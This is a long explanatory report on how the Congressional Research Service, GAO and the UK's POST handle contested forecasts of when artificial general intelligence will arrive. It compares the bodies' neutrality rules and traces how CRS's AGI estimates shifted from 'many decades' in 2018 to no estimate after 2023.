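# How nonpartisan legislative analysts present contested forecasts of artificial general intelligence

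## Who briefs lawmakers on AI, and what do AGI forecasts disagree about?

Legislative analysts are staff researchers who brief a whole legislature rather than one party. In the United States, many work at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and in the United Kingdom, at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). Their readers disagree, so an analyst who seems to favour one side risks losing the other's trust.

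Artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes that position harder to maintain. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Some leaders of AI developers think it could be a year or two away. The median forecast from one expert panel is 2050, and some sceptics think AGI will take centuries, if it comes at all. A legislature would have reason to act differently if it expected AGI in 2028 rather than 2050.

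### The three bodies

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, describes itself as "shared staff" to congressional committees and Members of Congress. A 1970 statute gave it its present role. Its analysts write reports and confidential memoranda, brief Members, testify and answer individual questions. *Innovations in Support and Products* (Taylor, 2023), a set of slides by a CRS manager, describes an "In Focus" as two pages in two columns and lists a 1,000-word limit for another product. Full reports run from a few pages to well over 100, according to *What Are CRS Reports*, a guide from FiscalNote, which sells policy-tracking software. A recent In Focus, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (CRS, 2026), covers the boom in AI spending and who might share in the wealth.

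Anyone can now read these products. The Library of Congress (2019) added the In Focus series to its public site in March 2019, and the Library of Congress (2026) counts more than 13,500 CRS products on Congress.gov. But published products are only part of what CRS tells lawmakers. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in the newsletter First Branch Forecast, reports that CRS published about 1,000 new reports in fiscal year 2024 and gave 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices. Most of those requests come from staff in a hurry. *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, from the Committee on House Administration, records that CRS's director, Karen Donfried, acknowledged a trade-off between speed and authority at a hearing in June 2026. She said an office that wants a fully cited memo on a very short deadline may get only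 the most urgent point. A staffer who needs a quick answer about when AGI will arrive may therefore get one with few of the qualifications that a long report would include.

GAO audits federal programmes for Congress, and one of its teams also explains new technologies to lawmakers. The team publishes two-page "Science & Tech Spotlights", in-depth technology assessments, papers on trends, and audits of federal agencies. The technology assessments include policy options, so they come closer to advice than a summary would. On the web page introducing the team's work, GAO acknowledges that readers may see AI as "the next industrial revolution or the latest tech bubble", then raises points both groups can accept, such as AI's cost and its potential for error.

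POST serves both Houses of the UK Parliament. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing on a science or technology topic that is traditionally about four pages long. MPs, peers and their staff are the main readers, but POST also publishes the notes for the public. First Branch Forecast calls POST the "gold standard" among parliamentary research bodies for openness and exchange with outsiders. POST has also studied its own audience, surveying 157 people for a 2017 project on the role of research in Parliament.

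### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a short undated brief from an organisation that tests AI systems, includes this definition alongside a rival scheme from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). They placed the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time at the "Emerging" level. DeepMind's scheme therefore counts some systems from 2023 as a weak form of AGI, while OpenAI's definition would require them to outperform people at most paid work.

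The definitions differ most on whether they include physical work. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for the research institute RAND Europe, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) interpret OpenAI's phrase as arguably including most physical labour. Other definitions cover only cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

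Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" and speaks of "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It operates through a computer as a remote employee would, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can direct machines and laboratory equipment.

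There is no agreed test for AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that none of the proposed benchmarks satisfies her. For example, she called it misguided to define human-level intelligence as a machine's ability to go online and make a million dollars.

### Four kinds of forecast

Company executives give some of the earliest dates. In his essay, which appeared in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and in the same sentence that it could be considerably further out. Later he gave it a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. He based this on a decade of steady gains from larger training runs, and made it conditional on the trend continuing, "which is not certain". Press coverage dropped many of these qualifications.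 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a "strong belief" that the world would face such systems within a year or two, and Scienceline reported that Amodei believes AGI is a couple of years off. Analysts who rely on the coverage will give lawmakers a firmer forecast than the one he made.

Statements like his carry an obvious conflict of interest, since a developer gains investors and attention if people think AGI is near. Negele and colleagues acknowledge these incentives and add that the same people have an unusually good view of forthcoming models. Some company dates are targets rather than forecasts. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lawmakers can learn from a target what a company is trying to do, but not how likely it is to succeed.

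AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, ran its last large survey in 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the results in 2024. According to Negele and colleagues, the median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" roughly a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s. They advise caution with these estimates because the respondents contradicted themselves between questions and recent progress had repeatedly surprised them. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

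The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, offers something fresher. Its panel gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The well-known median of 2050 answers a narrower question: when, if it comes before 2100? For a single forecaster who held both views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the even-odds date would fall some years after 2050. A briefing that reported "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave that out. (Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, so the 40% is only a guide.)

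Forecasting platforms let anyone enter a prediction on a question with published rules, then combine the entries. Metaculus is the platform cited most in debates about AGI. Negele and colleagues report that its community's median forecast for a general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020, but had moved up to 2031 by late 2024. The forecast has since moved slightly later, to October 2032 in Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026).

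Extrapolation extends a measured trend. The most commonly used trend today is in METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Negele and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months and projected that AI systems would complete month-long software tasks by 2031. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, which is nearly four years at seven months each, but about 19 months at the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR has since warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes the next points on the curve hard to establish. The trend also doesn't determine what task length would count as AGI.

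Some forecasters build the trend into a larger model or story. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's measure at 4 to 4.5 months. Other models give much later dates. In an older literature review, from 2023, the research institute Epoch AI compared forecasts of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution). The weighted average of formal models gave it about an 8% chance by 2030, and the average of judgement-based forecasts gave roughly 25%, a threefold gap that came from the choice of method alone.

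### Current forecasts, and where they part

| Source | Date made | Event forecast | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI systems better than most human experts at machine learning research | 2027, in a scenario | AI speeds up AI research |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI": above Nobel level in most relevant fields, no body | "Decent chance" in 1–2 years, "very strong chance" in the next few | Progress continues; could be considerably later |
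| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | A company target, not a probability |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 | Published criteria; no robotics |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | A harder set of tests, including a robot that assembles a scale model | October 2032 | Published criteria |
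| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | AI matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030–2040 | A "non-trivial chance" of earlier arrival; no claim that any date is likely |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | About 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s | Science continues without major disruption |
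| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The rows list forecasts of different events, and several of them could come true together. OpenAI could have its automated researcher in 2028 even if no AI system matches good lawyers, teachers and managers until 2050. Negele and colleagues describe such a sequence. AI research might be automated first, because its results are easy to check and its records are already machine-readable. The rest of science would follow, then other cognitive work, much of which depends on know-how that nobody has written down, and finally physical work. An analyst who summarizes the dates as "estimates range from 2027 to 2050" would wrongly imply that the forecasts all answer the same question.

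Differing definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts, because people also disagree about how soon similar systems will arrive. Amodei describes a system that would do nearly anything a person can do at a computer, and do it better than the most capable people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about something at least close to that, but Amodei expects it in the "next few" years, some two decades before the panel's median forecast.

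Forecasters disagree about whether present methods are enough to produce AGI. According to METR, some researchers think a few more years of scaling (more computing power, more data, larger models) will produce it, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. In an interview with Scienceline, Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, named two abilities that may be missing: learning continually from experience without forgetting, and learning from few examples, as children do.

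Part of this dispute is about training data. By late 2024 developers were training on most of the good text on the internet. They got around the shortage by having models attempt problems with checkable answers, mostly in code and mathematics, and learn from the attempts that worked. Negele and colleagues conclude that this weakens the case for a stall, but they note that the skills may not transfer to other tasks. For example, an assistant trained on American tax returns could struggle with European ones. Forecasters who expect good transfer will give early dates for all cognitive work, while those who expect poor transfer will give late dates for nearly everything except programming.

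The other large dispute is whether progress will speed up sharply once AI systems can design and test their successors. Amodei says this feedback loop has already started at Anthropic, and that one generation may build the next on its own in one to two years. One theoretical study that Negele and colleagues cite gives a 40% chance that such automation would compress three years of progress into four months. But limits on electricity and money could hold back this speedup, and new ideas may become harder to find. An analyst could help lawmakers more by explaining which of these assumptions each forecast date depends on than by giving the date alone.

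### Calibration, attribution and resolution

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated events a 70% chance. If about 14 happen, she is well calibrated. If only 8 happen, she was overconfident, and if all 20 happen, she was too cautious. Luck alone will often shift the count by two or so, so judging calibration takes many forecasts. AGI will arrive once or not at all, and that single outcome can't show whether a 30% forecast was a good one. An analyst has to look at how the same person or method did on other questions, and can check calibration only if those forecasts gave numbers rather than phrases like "a decent chance".

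Attribution means reporting a claim as someone else's, as the Congressional Research Service does when it writes of what "some observers describe" as a record investment boom. Resolution criteria are the rules, set in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. Metaculus publishes them for every question. Amodei lists the properties of powerful AI but does not say who would check for them or how.

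## What do the rules of CRS, GAO and POST require, and what do they leave to custom?

None of the main published rules at CRS, GAO or POST requires an analyst to give a range of dates for AGI, attribute every forecast to someone else, or leave dates out. The rules prohibit partisan bias and call for balance, and GAO's auditors must also disclose their sources and uncertainties. If AGI briefings show these three habits, custom explains them better than the rules do. CRS managers tightened the custom after disputes over conclusions that powerful people disliked.

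### CRS: a ban on bias and a custom of neutrality

Section 166 of Title 2 of the U.S. Code requires CRS to serve Congress "without partisan bias". The Librarian of Congress must hire CRS staff without regard to political affiliation and give CRS "complete research independence". The word "neutral" does not appear in the section.

When a committee asks, CRS must help it decide whether a bill is advisable, partly by "estimating the probable results" of the bill and its alternatives. An analyst could hardly estimate the results of an AI bill without some view of what AI systems will be able to do while the law is in force. CRS may also start studies, including studies of AGI, without a request from a Member.

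Section 166 does not forbid recommendations either. The practice of setting out options without choosing one is older than CRS. Officials argued about it in 1945, when Congress was planning to add senior experts to the Legislative Reference Service, which became CRS in 1970. Fisher (2019) recounts the argument in *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service*, a statement to the House committee that oversees CRS. Ernest Griffith, who ran the service, told Congress that the experts would prepare studies "without bias and without recommendations" and list alternatives if asked. Luther Evans, the Chief Assistant Librarian, disagreed and compared the experts to physicians, who sometimes have to give an opinion on a case. Griffith then accepted that an expert could say "in my opinion, it would be thus and so" and give reasons.

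Louis Fisher worked at CRS from 1970 to 2006 as a specialist in the separation of powers, and for most of that time his managers let him take positions. Between 1985 and 1995 he testified 11 times against proposals for a presidential item veto, the power to strike single items from a spending bill. CRS managers reviewed and approved the testimony. He says he had worked there 33 years before anyone told him CRS had a policy of "neutrality".

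CRS also reviews every product internally. Its Editorial and Review Office checks more than 30 forms of written product and presentation for "objectivity, authoritativeness, nonpartisanship, confidentiality, currency, accuracy and clarity". These words leave reviewers a lot of room for interpretation. They could disagree, for example, about whether objectivity requires an analyst to say that a forecast has weak support or to leave that judgment out.

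### GAO: findings in audits, options in technology assessments

GAO's written rules are far more detailed and differ by product. Its audits follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The latest revision applies to performance audits, which examine how well a programme works, if they begin on or after December 15, 2025.

GAO's *Report Content*, which sets out the Yellow Book's rules for audit reports, calls for auditors to state their own conclusions. These should be logical inferences from the findings, "not merely a summary" of them. If the findings are significant, auditors should recommend corrective action. They should also report the kinds and sources of their evidence. If important evidence is uncertain and omitting this would mislead readers, they should describe the uncertainty alongside the finding it affects.

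Further guidance says auditors should name sources, methods and assumptions so that readers "can judge how much weight to give the evidence reported". It also advises against adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism or a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. One form of quality control is to have an experienced auditor from outside the team check that the facts, figures and dates are correct and that the conclusions follow from the evidence.

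If a GAO auditor found that a federal agency had neglected its duty to plan for advanced AI, the auditor could report this in GAO's name and recommend that the agency write a plan. CRS does not issue recommendations to agencies. GAO's power to reach findings is less useful for judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive. An audit compares what an agency did with what it should have done, usually using evidence that already exists in records and interviews, and there are no records of a future arrival date.

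Most of GAO's writing on new technology falls under different guidance. GAO (2019) planned to develop methods and standards for its technology assessments "separate from those covering our audit work". Its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) now guides the teams that write the assessments. The handbook traces the assessments to Congress's 2002 instruction to run a pilot and to a later appropriations act that provided up to $2.5 million. It is mostly advice, offering "tools to consider", but the assessments must still meet GAO's general standards for accurate, credible and balanced information.

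Many assessments include policy options, a list of possible actions. Under the handbook, these options are not recommendations and do not endorse a course of action, and teams should not give them a single overall ranking. Teams can still compare them on cost, feasibility, time frame or degree of uncertainty, so that readers see the trade-offs. For example, a 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine listed 11 options, with points to consider for each.

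These limits apply to courses of action. The handbook does not stop a team from writing that one forecast has better evidence than another, and parts of it encourage such judgements. Teams assessing an emerging technology should work out what is known and unknown, use existing data, and otherwise "extrapolate, where possible". They should seek out people with different points of view, but also weigh what those people tell them "to avoid undue influence", which plainly applies to input from an AI company's chief executive.

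### POST: a balanced board and a short editorial policy

POST's published rules are much shorter. According to POST's *Editorial policy*, its briefings "often include a variety of views and sources" so that Parliament can understand the range of opinions, and those opinions are not the views of POST or its authors. Authors often interview people in universities, industry, government and charities to map the evidence and to "balance the interests of different stakeholders". Balancing interests differs from weighing evidence, because an AI developer and a sceptical professor could have equally legitimate interests in a briefing on AGI while one of them has a much better argument.

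POST relies on its board for political balance. According to POST's *About our board*, the board meets quarterly and consists of MPs and peers in rough proportion to party strength, experts nominated by the National Academies, and representatives of parliamentary teams. The five MPs listed are three Labour members, a Conservative and a Liberal Democrat. The board discusses proposals for POSTnotes and advises on topics, which should make it hard for one party to steer the programme. Its party balance offers less protection against one side's influence when AI companies and academics disagree.

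The board seems to have less power over topics than it once did. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an older, undated guide from a network of parliamentary technology offices, reported that the board determined all of POST's activities. Under the current editorial policy, the authors and the Head of POST decide what to cover, "sometimes" after consulting the board. POST could therefore choose on its own to write about AGI timelines.

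External review at POST has also become looser, at least in writing. EPTA described "extensive external peer review" of every POST publication by specialists from government, universities, business and campaign groups, and called it a key feature of the process. Under the current editorial policy, POST's own expert staff will peer review a briefing, and outside experts "may also be invited" to do so. The practice may have changed less than the wording, since POST's *What we do* still describes "extensive consultation with experts and stakeholders". But the rules don't guarantee that an outside forecaster has checked a POST briefing on AGI.

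### From rule to sentence

| Habit | CRS | GAO | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a range | Statute silent | Handbook encourages low, middle and high estimates for the effects of policy options | Policy encourages a range of opinions; silent on numerical ranges |
| Attributing claims | Statute silent; staff report pressure from reviewers | Yellow Book requires audits to report kinds and sources of evidence | Policy encourages a variety of views and disowns them |
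| Leaving out dates | Statute silent; the duty to estimate "probable results" points the other way | Both rulebooks silent; handbook encourages extrapolation | Policy silent; rare updates make dates risky |

GAO suggests that teams show uncertainty with high, middle and low estimates, or with best, likely and worst cases. The advice concerns the effects of policy options, but a team could fairly easily apply it to AGI arrival dates. The team might write, "AGI could arrive between 2029 and 2060, with 2040 the central estimate" (the dates are invented). The middle value is where the analyst thinks the truth probably lies.

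POST encourages a range of opinions. Its policy would also allow an author to give a range of estimates, but it leads her more directly to a sentence like "some experts expect AGI within a few years, while others expect it to take decades". The most extreme people she quotes set the width of that range, so interviewing ten more people can widen it but not narrow it, even if all ten agree with each other. A range of estimates ought to narrow as evidence comes in.

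Attribution has a similar split. In an audit, naming a source lets readers trace the evidence behind a conclusion, but the auditor still has to draw the conclusion. An auditor who quoted Amodei's forecast for powerful AI would show readers where the claim came from. If a finding depended on the forecast, she would also have to disclose its weaknesses as evidence, which would presumably include Amodei's financial stake and the lack of any agreed test for "powerful AI".

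First Branch Forecast quotes 2019 testimony to Congress by the president of the CRS staff union, who said reviewers had prevented some analysts from synthesizing new perspectives and told them to "focus only on what others have said". This is the clearest evidence linking a review procedure to the habit of attributing views to others, but it comes from one side of a labour dispute and does not include a count of cases.

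No rule at any of the three bodies forbids predicting when a technology will be ready, but the format of GAO's short products makes it easy to leave dates out. The Spotlight on drone swarms, reproduced in GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), explains what the technology is and how it works, then addresses the question "How mature is it?" Some longer assessments use technology readiness levels, a standard scale for how close a technology is to practical use. One GAO team used the scale to rate methods of climate engineering. Both approaches describe where a technology stands today, so the author doesn't have to say when it will be ready. They work less well for AGI, because researchers don't agree on what the finished product would be.

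### Why attribution is the safe choice

Suppose a CRS analyst writes that AGI is unlikely before 2035, and it arrives in 2031. Any Member can read her sentence aloud at the next hearing on CRS's budget. If she instead writes that some company executives expect AGI by 2028 while other researchers expect it decades later, her sentence will still be true whatever happens. A correct forecast would earn CRS little credit, because few people go back to old briefings to praise their accuracy. Even an analyst who expected to be right nine times out of ten could reasonably decide not to forecast, because the one error could cause more trouble than the nine correct forecasts were worth.

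The nearest example of an institution being embarrassed by a wrong number is GAO's 1992 estimate that President Reagan could have saved up to $70 billion over six years with an item veto. Senator Robert Byrd asked Fisher to check the estimate, and Fisher, using the same data, put the savings at $2–3 billion at most. Later that year the head of GAO, Charles Bowsher, wrote to Byrd that the savings could have been "close to zero" and that he regretted the "misleading impression" the $70 billion figure had created. His letter appeared in the Congressional Record in 1996. GAO was estimating what an item veto would have saved in the past, which isn't quite forecasting, and the story comes from Fisher himself. It still shows what an institution risks when it publishes an uncertain number as its own, although the lasting damage to GAO seems to have been small.

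The disputes that critics of CRS cite most often are a different matter, because none of them began with a failed forecast.

#### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies for lawmakers, and stopped funding it in 1995. First Branch Forecast attributes the decision to Speaker Newt Gingrich's promise to shrink government, beginning with Congress. The same campaign cut both spending on committee staff and the number of staff at GAO and CRS by more than 20%. The newsletter argues that, whatever Gingrich intended, the cuts moved expertise and power towards the House leadership. GAO's histories record only that Congress defunded OTA.

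None of these accounts attributes OTA's closure to a wrong prediction or a particular report, so the closure is weak evidence that Congress punishes bad forecasts. But the surviving offices learned that Congress could abolish such an office even if its work was generally good. First Branch Forecast says CRS managers responded to the threats of that period by changing how the service dealt with Congress, and cites a former senior specialist who saw managers begin to lower its public profile. That seems plausible, but the neutrality policy came in 2004, nine years after the closure, and could easily have had other causes.

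#### Louis Fisher

Fisher's dispute began with an academic article he had written about the decision to go to war in Iraq, which the *Washington Post* columnist David Broder drew on late in 2003. In the article, Fisher examined six Bush administration claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and judged them all empty. Henry Hyde wrote to the newspaper to defend the Iraq resolution, which the House committee he chaired had reported.

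In January 2004 CRS's director, Daniel Mulhollan, sent Fisher a memo admonishing him for criticizing both branches of government on a subject he covered for Congress. Mulhollan complained of "damage to CRS in fulfilling its responsibility to provide unbiased analysis". Fisher says that managers began that month to direct analysts to be neutral both in their work and in what they said and wrote outside it.

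CRS's response was harsher than the reaction it feared. According to Fisher, Hyde's staff told him that they objected to Broder's column, not to Fisher's own article, and lawyers for the Library of Congress concluded that he had a right to publish the article. The Library moved him to its law library in March 2006. First Branch Forecast describes another quarrel that year, in which an analyst accurately summarized his own report on whistleblowers for a journalist and a committee chair objected. The director apparently ordered the analyst to apologize or lose his job, and he ended up elsewhere in the Library. The newsletter doesn't name him. The outcome matches Fisher's transfer, but Fisher's 2019 statement doesn't mention the episode.

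#### The 2012 tax report

The evidence on the tax report is thinner. First Branch Forecast says CRS withdrew a report by its analyst Thomas Hungerford on the effects of tax policies after some Members of Congress disliked his conclusions, and later reissued it with some of the language softened but the conclusions intact. The account is brief, was written 14 years later by a critic of CRS's management, and does not include CRS's explanation.

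#### What the disputes do to the argument

Fisher and Hungerford each ran into trouble soon after publication because someone powerful disliked their conclusions, and whether they were right hardly mattered. This changes the incentive argument and, for AGI, makes it stronger. An analyst who wrote that the earliest company forecasts were implausible, or that they deserved to be taken seriously, would annoy some lawmakers this year, and events might not vindicate her for decades. By quoting other people, she avoids both the immediate trouble and the risk of being proved wrong later.

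There is good evidence that this does not always hold. In January 2006, two years after the neutrality policy began, CRS analysts concluded in a memorandum that it was "unlikely" that Congress had authorized the Bush administration's programme of warrantless communications surveillance. An intelligence committee chairman was "extremely upset", according to *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists. But the former CRS analyst Richard Grimmett said in a court declaration that nobody disciplined the analysts and that colleagues considered their work exemplary. CRS could evidently tolerate a probability judgement in its own voice on a highly divisive subject.

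### The case for neutrality, and the case against

CRS is concerned with appearing impartial as much as with being accurate. In 2009 it dismissed Morris Davis, a division chief and former Guantanamo prosecutor, after he criticized the military commissions in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Library's general counsel, Elizabeth Pugh, said that staff must avoid conduct that would "undermine the appearance of objectivity and non-partisanship". The concern is reasonable, because a Member who has read an analyst's opinions in the newspaper may doubt the analyst's next memo, however careful it is.

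Grimmett replied in his declaration that the 1970 law prohibits partisan bias but does not require neutrality, and that there is no fully neutral way to address a contested policy issue. In his experience, almost all complaints came from people whose views the analysis did not support. Fisher adds that, to his knowledge, no Member or staffer ever declined his help because of his opinions. This is limited evidence, because a Member who distrusted him could have called someone else.

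FAS points out that Congress may not want independent analysis of its most divisive questions, a possibility neither man addresses. Congress closed OTA, and its leaders stayed silent while CRS's management fought Davis in court. FAS also notes that most CRS reports cause no controversy and that only a few involve a judgement on a public dispute. A report on AGI timelines could fall into either group, depending on how many lawmakers have already taken a position.

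Criticism from inside CRS continued long after Mulhollan's memo. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, told First Branch Forecast that CRS for a time instructed analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". In January 2018 a group of current and former analysts complained in a letter to the director and the Librarian of Congress that on some controversial topics CRS had become "a neutral compiler of facts and opinions". FAS's *Does CRS Need to “Recalibrate Its Objectivity”?* (2018) quotes the letter, which argued that CRS was failing to assess whether those facts and opinions were credible. E&E News reported similar complaints the same year, often about reports on climate science.

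Most of these witnesses are former employees, and several had quarrelled with the management they describe. But their accounts agree across 15 years, and they are right about what the law requires. The evidence is much weaker on how often the custom shapes reports today. Most of the complaints date from before Karen Donfried became director in 2024.

### Pages, people and dates that go stale

Some caution comes from practical limits on time and space. GAO takes three months to produce a two-page Spotlight. A careful sentence about one forecast needs the event, the date, the probability, any conditions and the forecaster's name, which takes about 40 words. Five such sentences would fill a fifth of a 1,000-word briefing. An author with two pages will be tempted to replace them with one line saying that experts disagree. But lack of space can't explain leaving out dates altogether, since "by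 2040" is shorter than "in the coming decades".

The three bodies also differ greatly in staff. GAO had 49 people on its science and technology team in 2019 and projected 175 for 2025, with dozens of doctorates among them. From 2019 to early 2025, the team published 32 technology assessments and 53 Spotlights. It also answers urgent questions from Members, sometimes within 24 hours. POST is much smaller: EPTA counted six specialists and five or six visiting fellows, though that figure is old.

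CRS has roughly 600 employees and receives about 125 custom requests a year per employee, counting those who aren't analysts. In fiscal year 2024, according to First Branch Forecast, its staff also wrote 2,500 confidential memos and 6,500 bill summaries. Few employees now hold the senior posts that Congress created for experts. Fisher counted 18 senior specialists in 1988 and two in 2019, and says the grade below fell from about 38 people to about three. An analyst without that seniority will find it harder to tell a committee that a famous company executive's forecast is weak.

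Donfried told Congress in 2026 that CRS had tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years to help with its backlog of summaries. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that less than 3% of the results met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and developers.

Updating matters more for AGI than for most subjects because the forecasts change quickly. CRS revised about 1,700 reports in fiscal year 2024. POST does not normally update a briefing when new information appears, though it may if it has the resources. If POST had published Metaculus's median forecast for AGI in 2020, the figure could still have been on its website in late 2024, by which time the median date was about 39 years sooner. An author who knows that nobody will revise her briefing has good reason to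 leave out predicted dates, or at least to say when each forecast was made.

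## What have these bodies written about when AGI might arrive?

CRS used to give Congress rough estimates of when AGI would arrive. From 2018 to 2020, one of its reports put the wait at "many decades", and in 2021 another put it at "a decade or longer". Five CRS texts on AI from 2023 to 2026 give no estimate. CRS managers began directing analysts to be neutral in 2004, so that instruction alone can't explain why the estimates disappeared almost twenty years later.

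There is much less evidence on GAO and the UK bodies. It shows a little about how they describe AI today and almost nothing about how they treat forecasts of when AGI might arrive.

### "Many decades": 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 CRS published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report on military uses of AI. Hoadley and Lucas (2018) divided AI into two categories. "Narrow AI" handles specific problems, such as playing a game or recognizing an image, and they put every existing system in that category. "General AI" means systems with human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks, which is close to most definitions of AGI. They wrote that experts "generally agree that it will be many decades" before the field develops general AI.

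That is a firm claim, even though it gives no year or probability. If "many" means at least three, it implies that AGI will not arrive before about 2048. The sentence names none of the experts and mentions no dissenters. Its only source for what experts believed, cited in a footnote, is three pages of a White House committee's report from October 2016, which was already 18 months old.

The claim remained in the report through at least two updates. Sayler (2019) took over the report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and made only small changes to the sentence's wording, though she revised much of the text around it. The next sentence gives a new figure for AI investment in each edition: $20–30 billion from US technology companies in 2016, $8 billion from venture capitalists in 2018, and $18.5 billion in 2019. Sayler also revised the summary of analysts' views on how AI would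 affect combat, changing Hoadley and Lucas's "a larger number of experts" to "most" when describing those who expected at least gradual change. She was evidently willing to update a statement about the balance of opinion, but she left the one about AGI essentially unchanged.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) repeats the claim, but its footnote no longer points to the original source. The footnote reads "Ibid., pp. 7-9", which refers to the work cited in the previous note. In the 2018 and 2019 editions, that work was the White House report. The 2020 edition has a new note in between, so "Ibid." now refers to a Pentagon guide to machine learning for managers and officers. The page numbers did not change, which suggests an editing slip. CRS reviews its products for accuracy and currency, but reviewers can easily miss a sentence that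 nobody has rewritten. The White House report was also four years old by then.

The estimate was reasonable in 2020, when forecasters on Metaculus also expected AGI to be many decades away. By late 2024 they no longer did. An office still using the 2020 edition then could not have told from the sentence that the expert opinion dated from 2016.

CRS handled another disputed forecast better in the same report. Hoadley and Lucas described three positions on how much AI would change combat, from minimal to revolutionary change, and gave each its own section. They said in the summary that only "a small number of analysts" expected minimal effects. This showed readers how wide the disagreement was and roughly where most people stood, whereas on AGI they gave only the majority view.

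### "A decade or longer": 2021

Six months after the 2020 edition, CRS gave Congress a much shorter minimum estimate of the time until general AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a broad overview of the field, CRS science and technology analyst Laurie Harris (2021) wrote that most analysts considered general AI "unlikely to occur for a decade or longer".

Of all these passages, hers comes closest to a forecast with a date and a probability. "Unlikely" puts the chance below one in two, and a decade from May 2021 ends in May 2031. If AGI arrives before then, that would be surprising but wouldn't strictly prove the forecast wrong. A numerical probability would have shown how surprising, since "unlikely" could mean 40% or 4%. A legislature might prepare for AGI if the chance were 40% but ignore it at 4%.

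The two CRS estimates are compatible, because "a decade or longer" includes many decades. But CRS's shortest estimate fell from perhaps 30 years to ten between the two reports, and neither explains why. Differing definitions may be part of the reason. Harris described general AI as showing intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks, without requiring it to match people, and an easier standard should be met sooner. On the same page she noted research showing that different definitions of AI can produce significantly different forecasts of its applications, and this problem also affects comparisons between the two CRS reports.

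The sentence has no footnote, so a reader can't find out who the analysts were, how many Harris had in mind or when they gave their views. She also referred readers interested in national security to Sayler's report, which attributes a forecast of "many decades" to experts in general. A staffer who read both would have had no way to choose between the two forecasts.

Harris described a disagreement that the earlier report had left out. Some researchers, she wrote, think that gradual refinement of existing tools will produce general AI, while others think it needs a new breakthrough. Forecasters still disagree about this. She did not connect the disagreement to when AGI might arrive, but lawmakers could have, because anyone who thinks refinement is enough has reason to expect AGI sooner.

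### No time at all: 2023 to 2025

CRS published a new overview in August 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, left out the estimate and no longer divided AI into narrow and general. She reported instead that people described the models behind the new chatbots as "general-purpose AI", meaning that developers can adapt them to a wide range of tasks. The term resembles "artificial general intelligence" but is a much weaker claim, because a model can be adaptable to many tasks and do all of them worse than a person would. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two, and the overview doesn't explain the difference because it doesn't mention AGI.

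The overview contains material that could support a forecast. Harris described the "winters" in which AI research slowed, partly because problems turned out to be harder than researchers had expected. She also quoted Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that yearly improvement on many benchmarks was still "marginal" and that AI models were starting to speed up scientific progress. The first finding might suggest a longer wait for AGI than the second, but Harris left readers to decide which mattered more.

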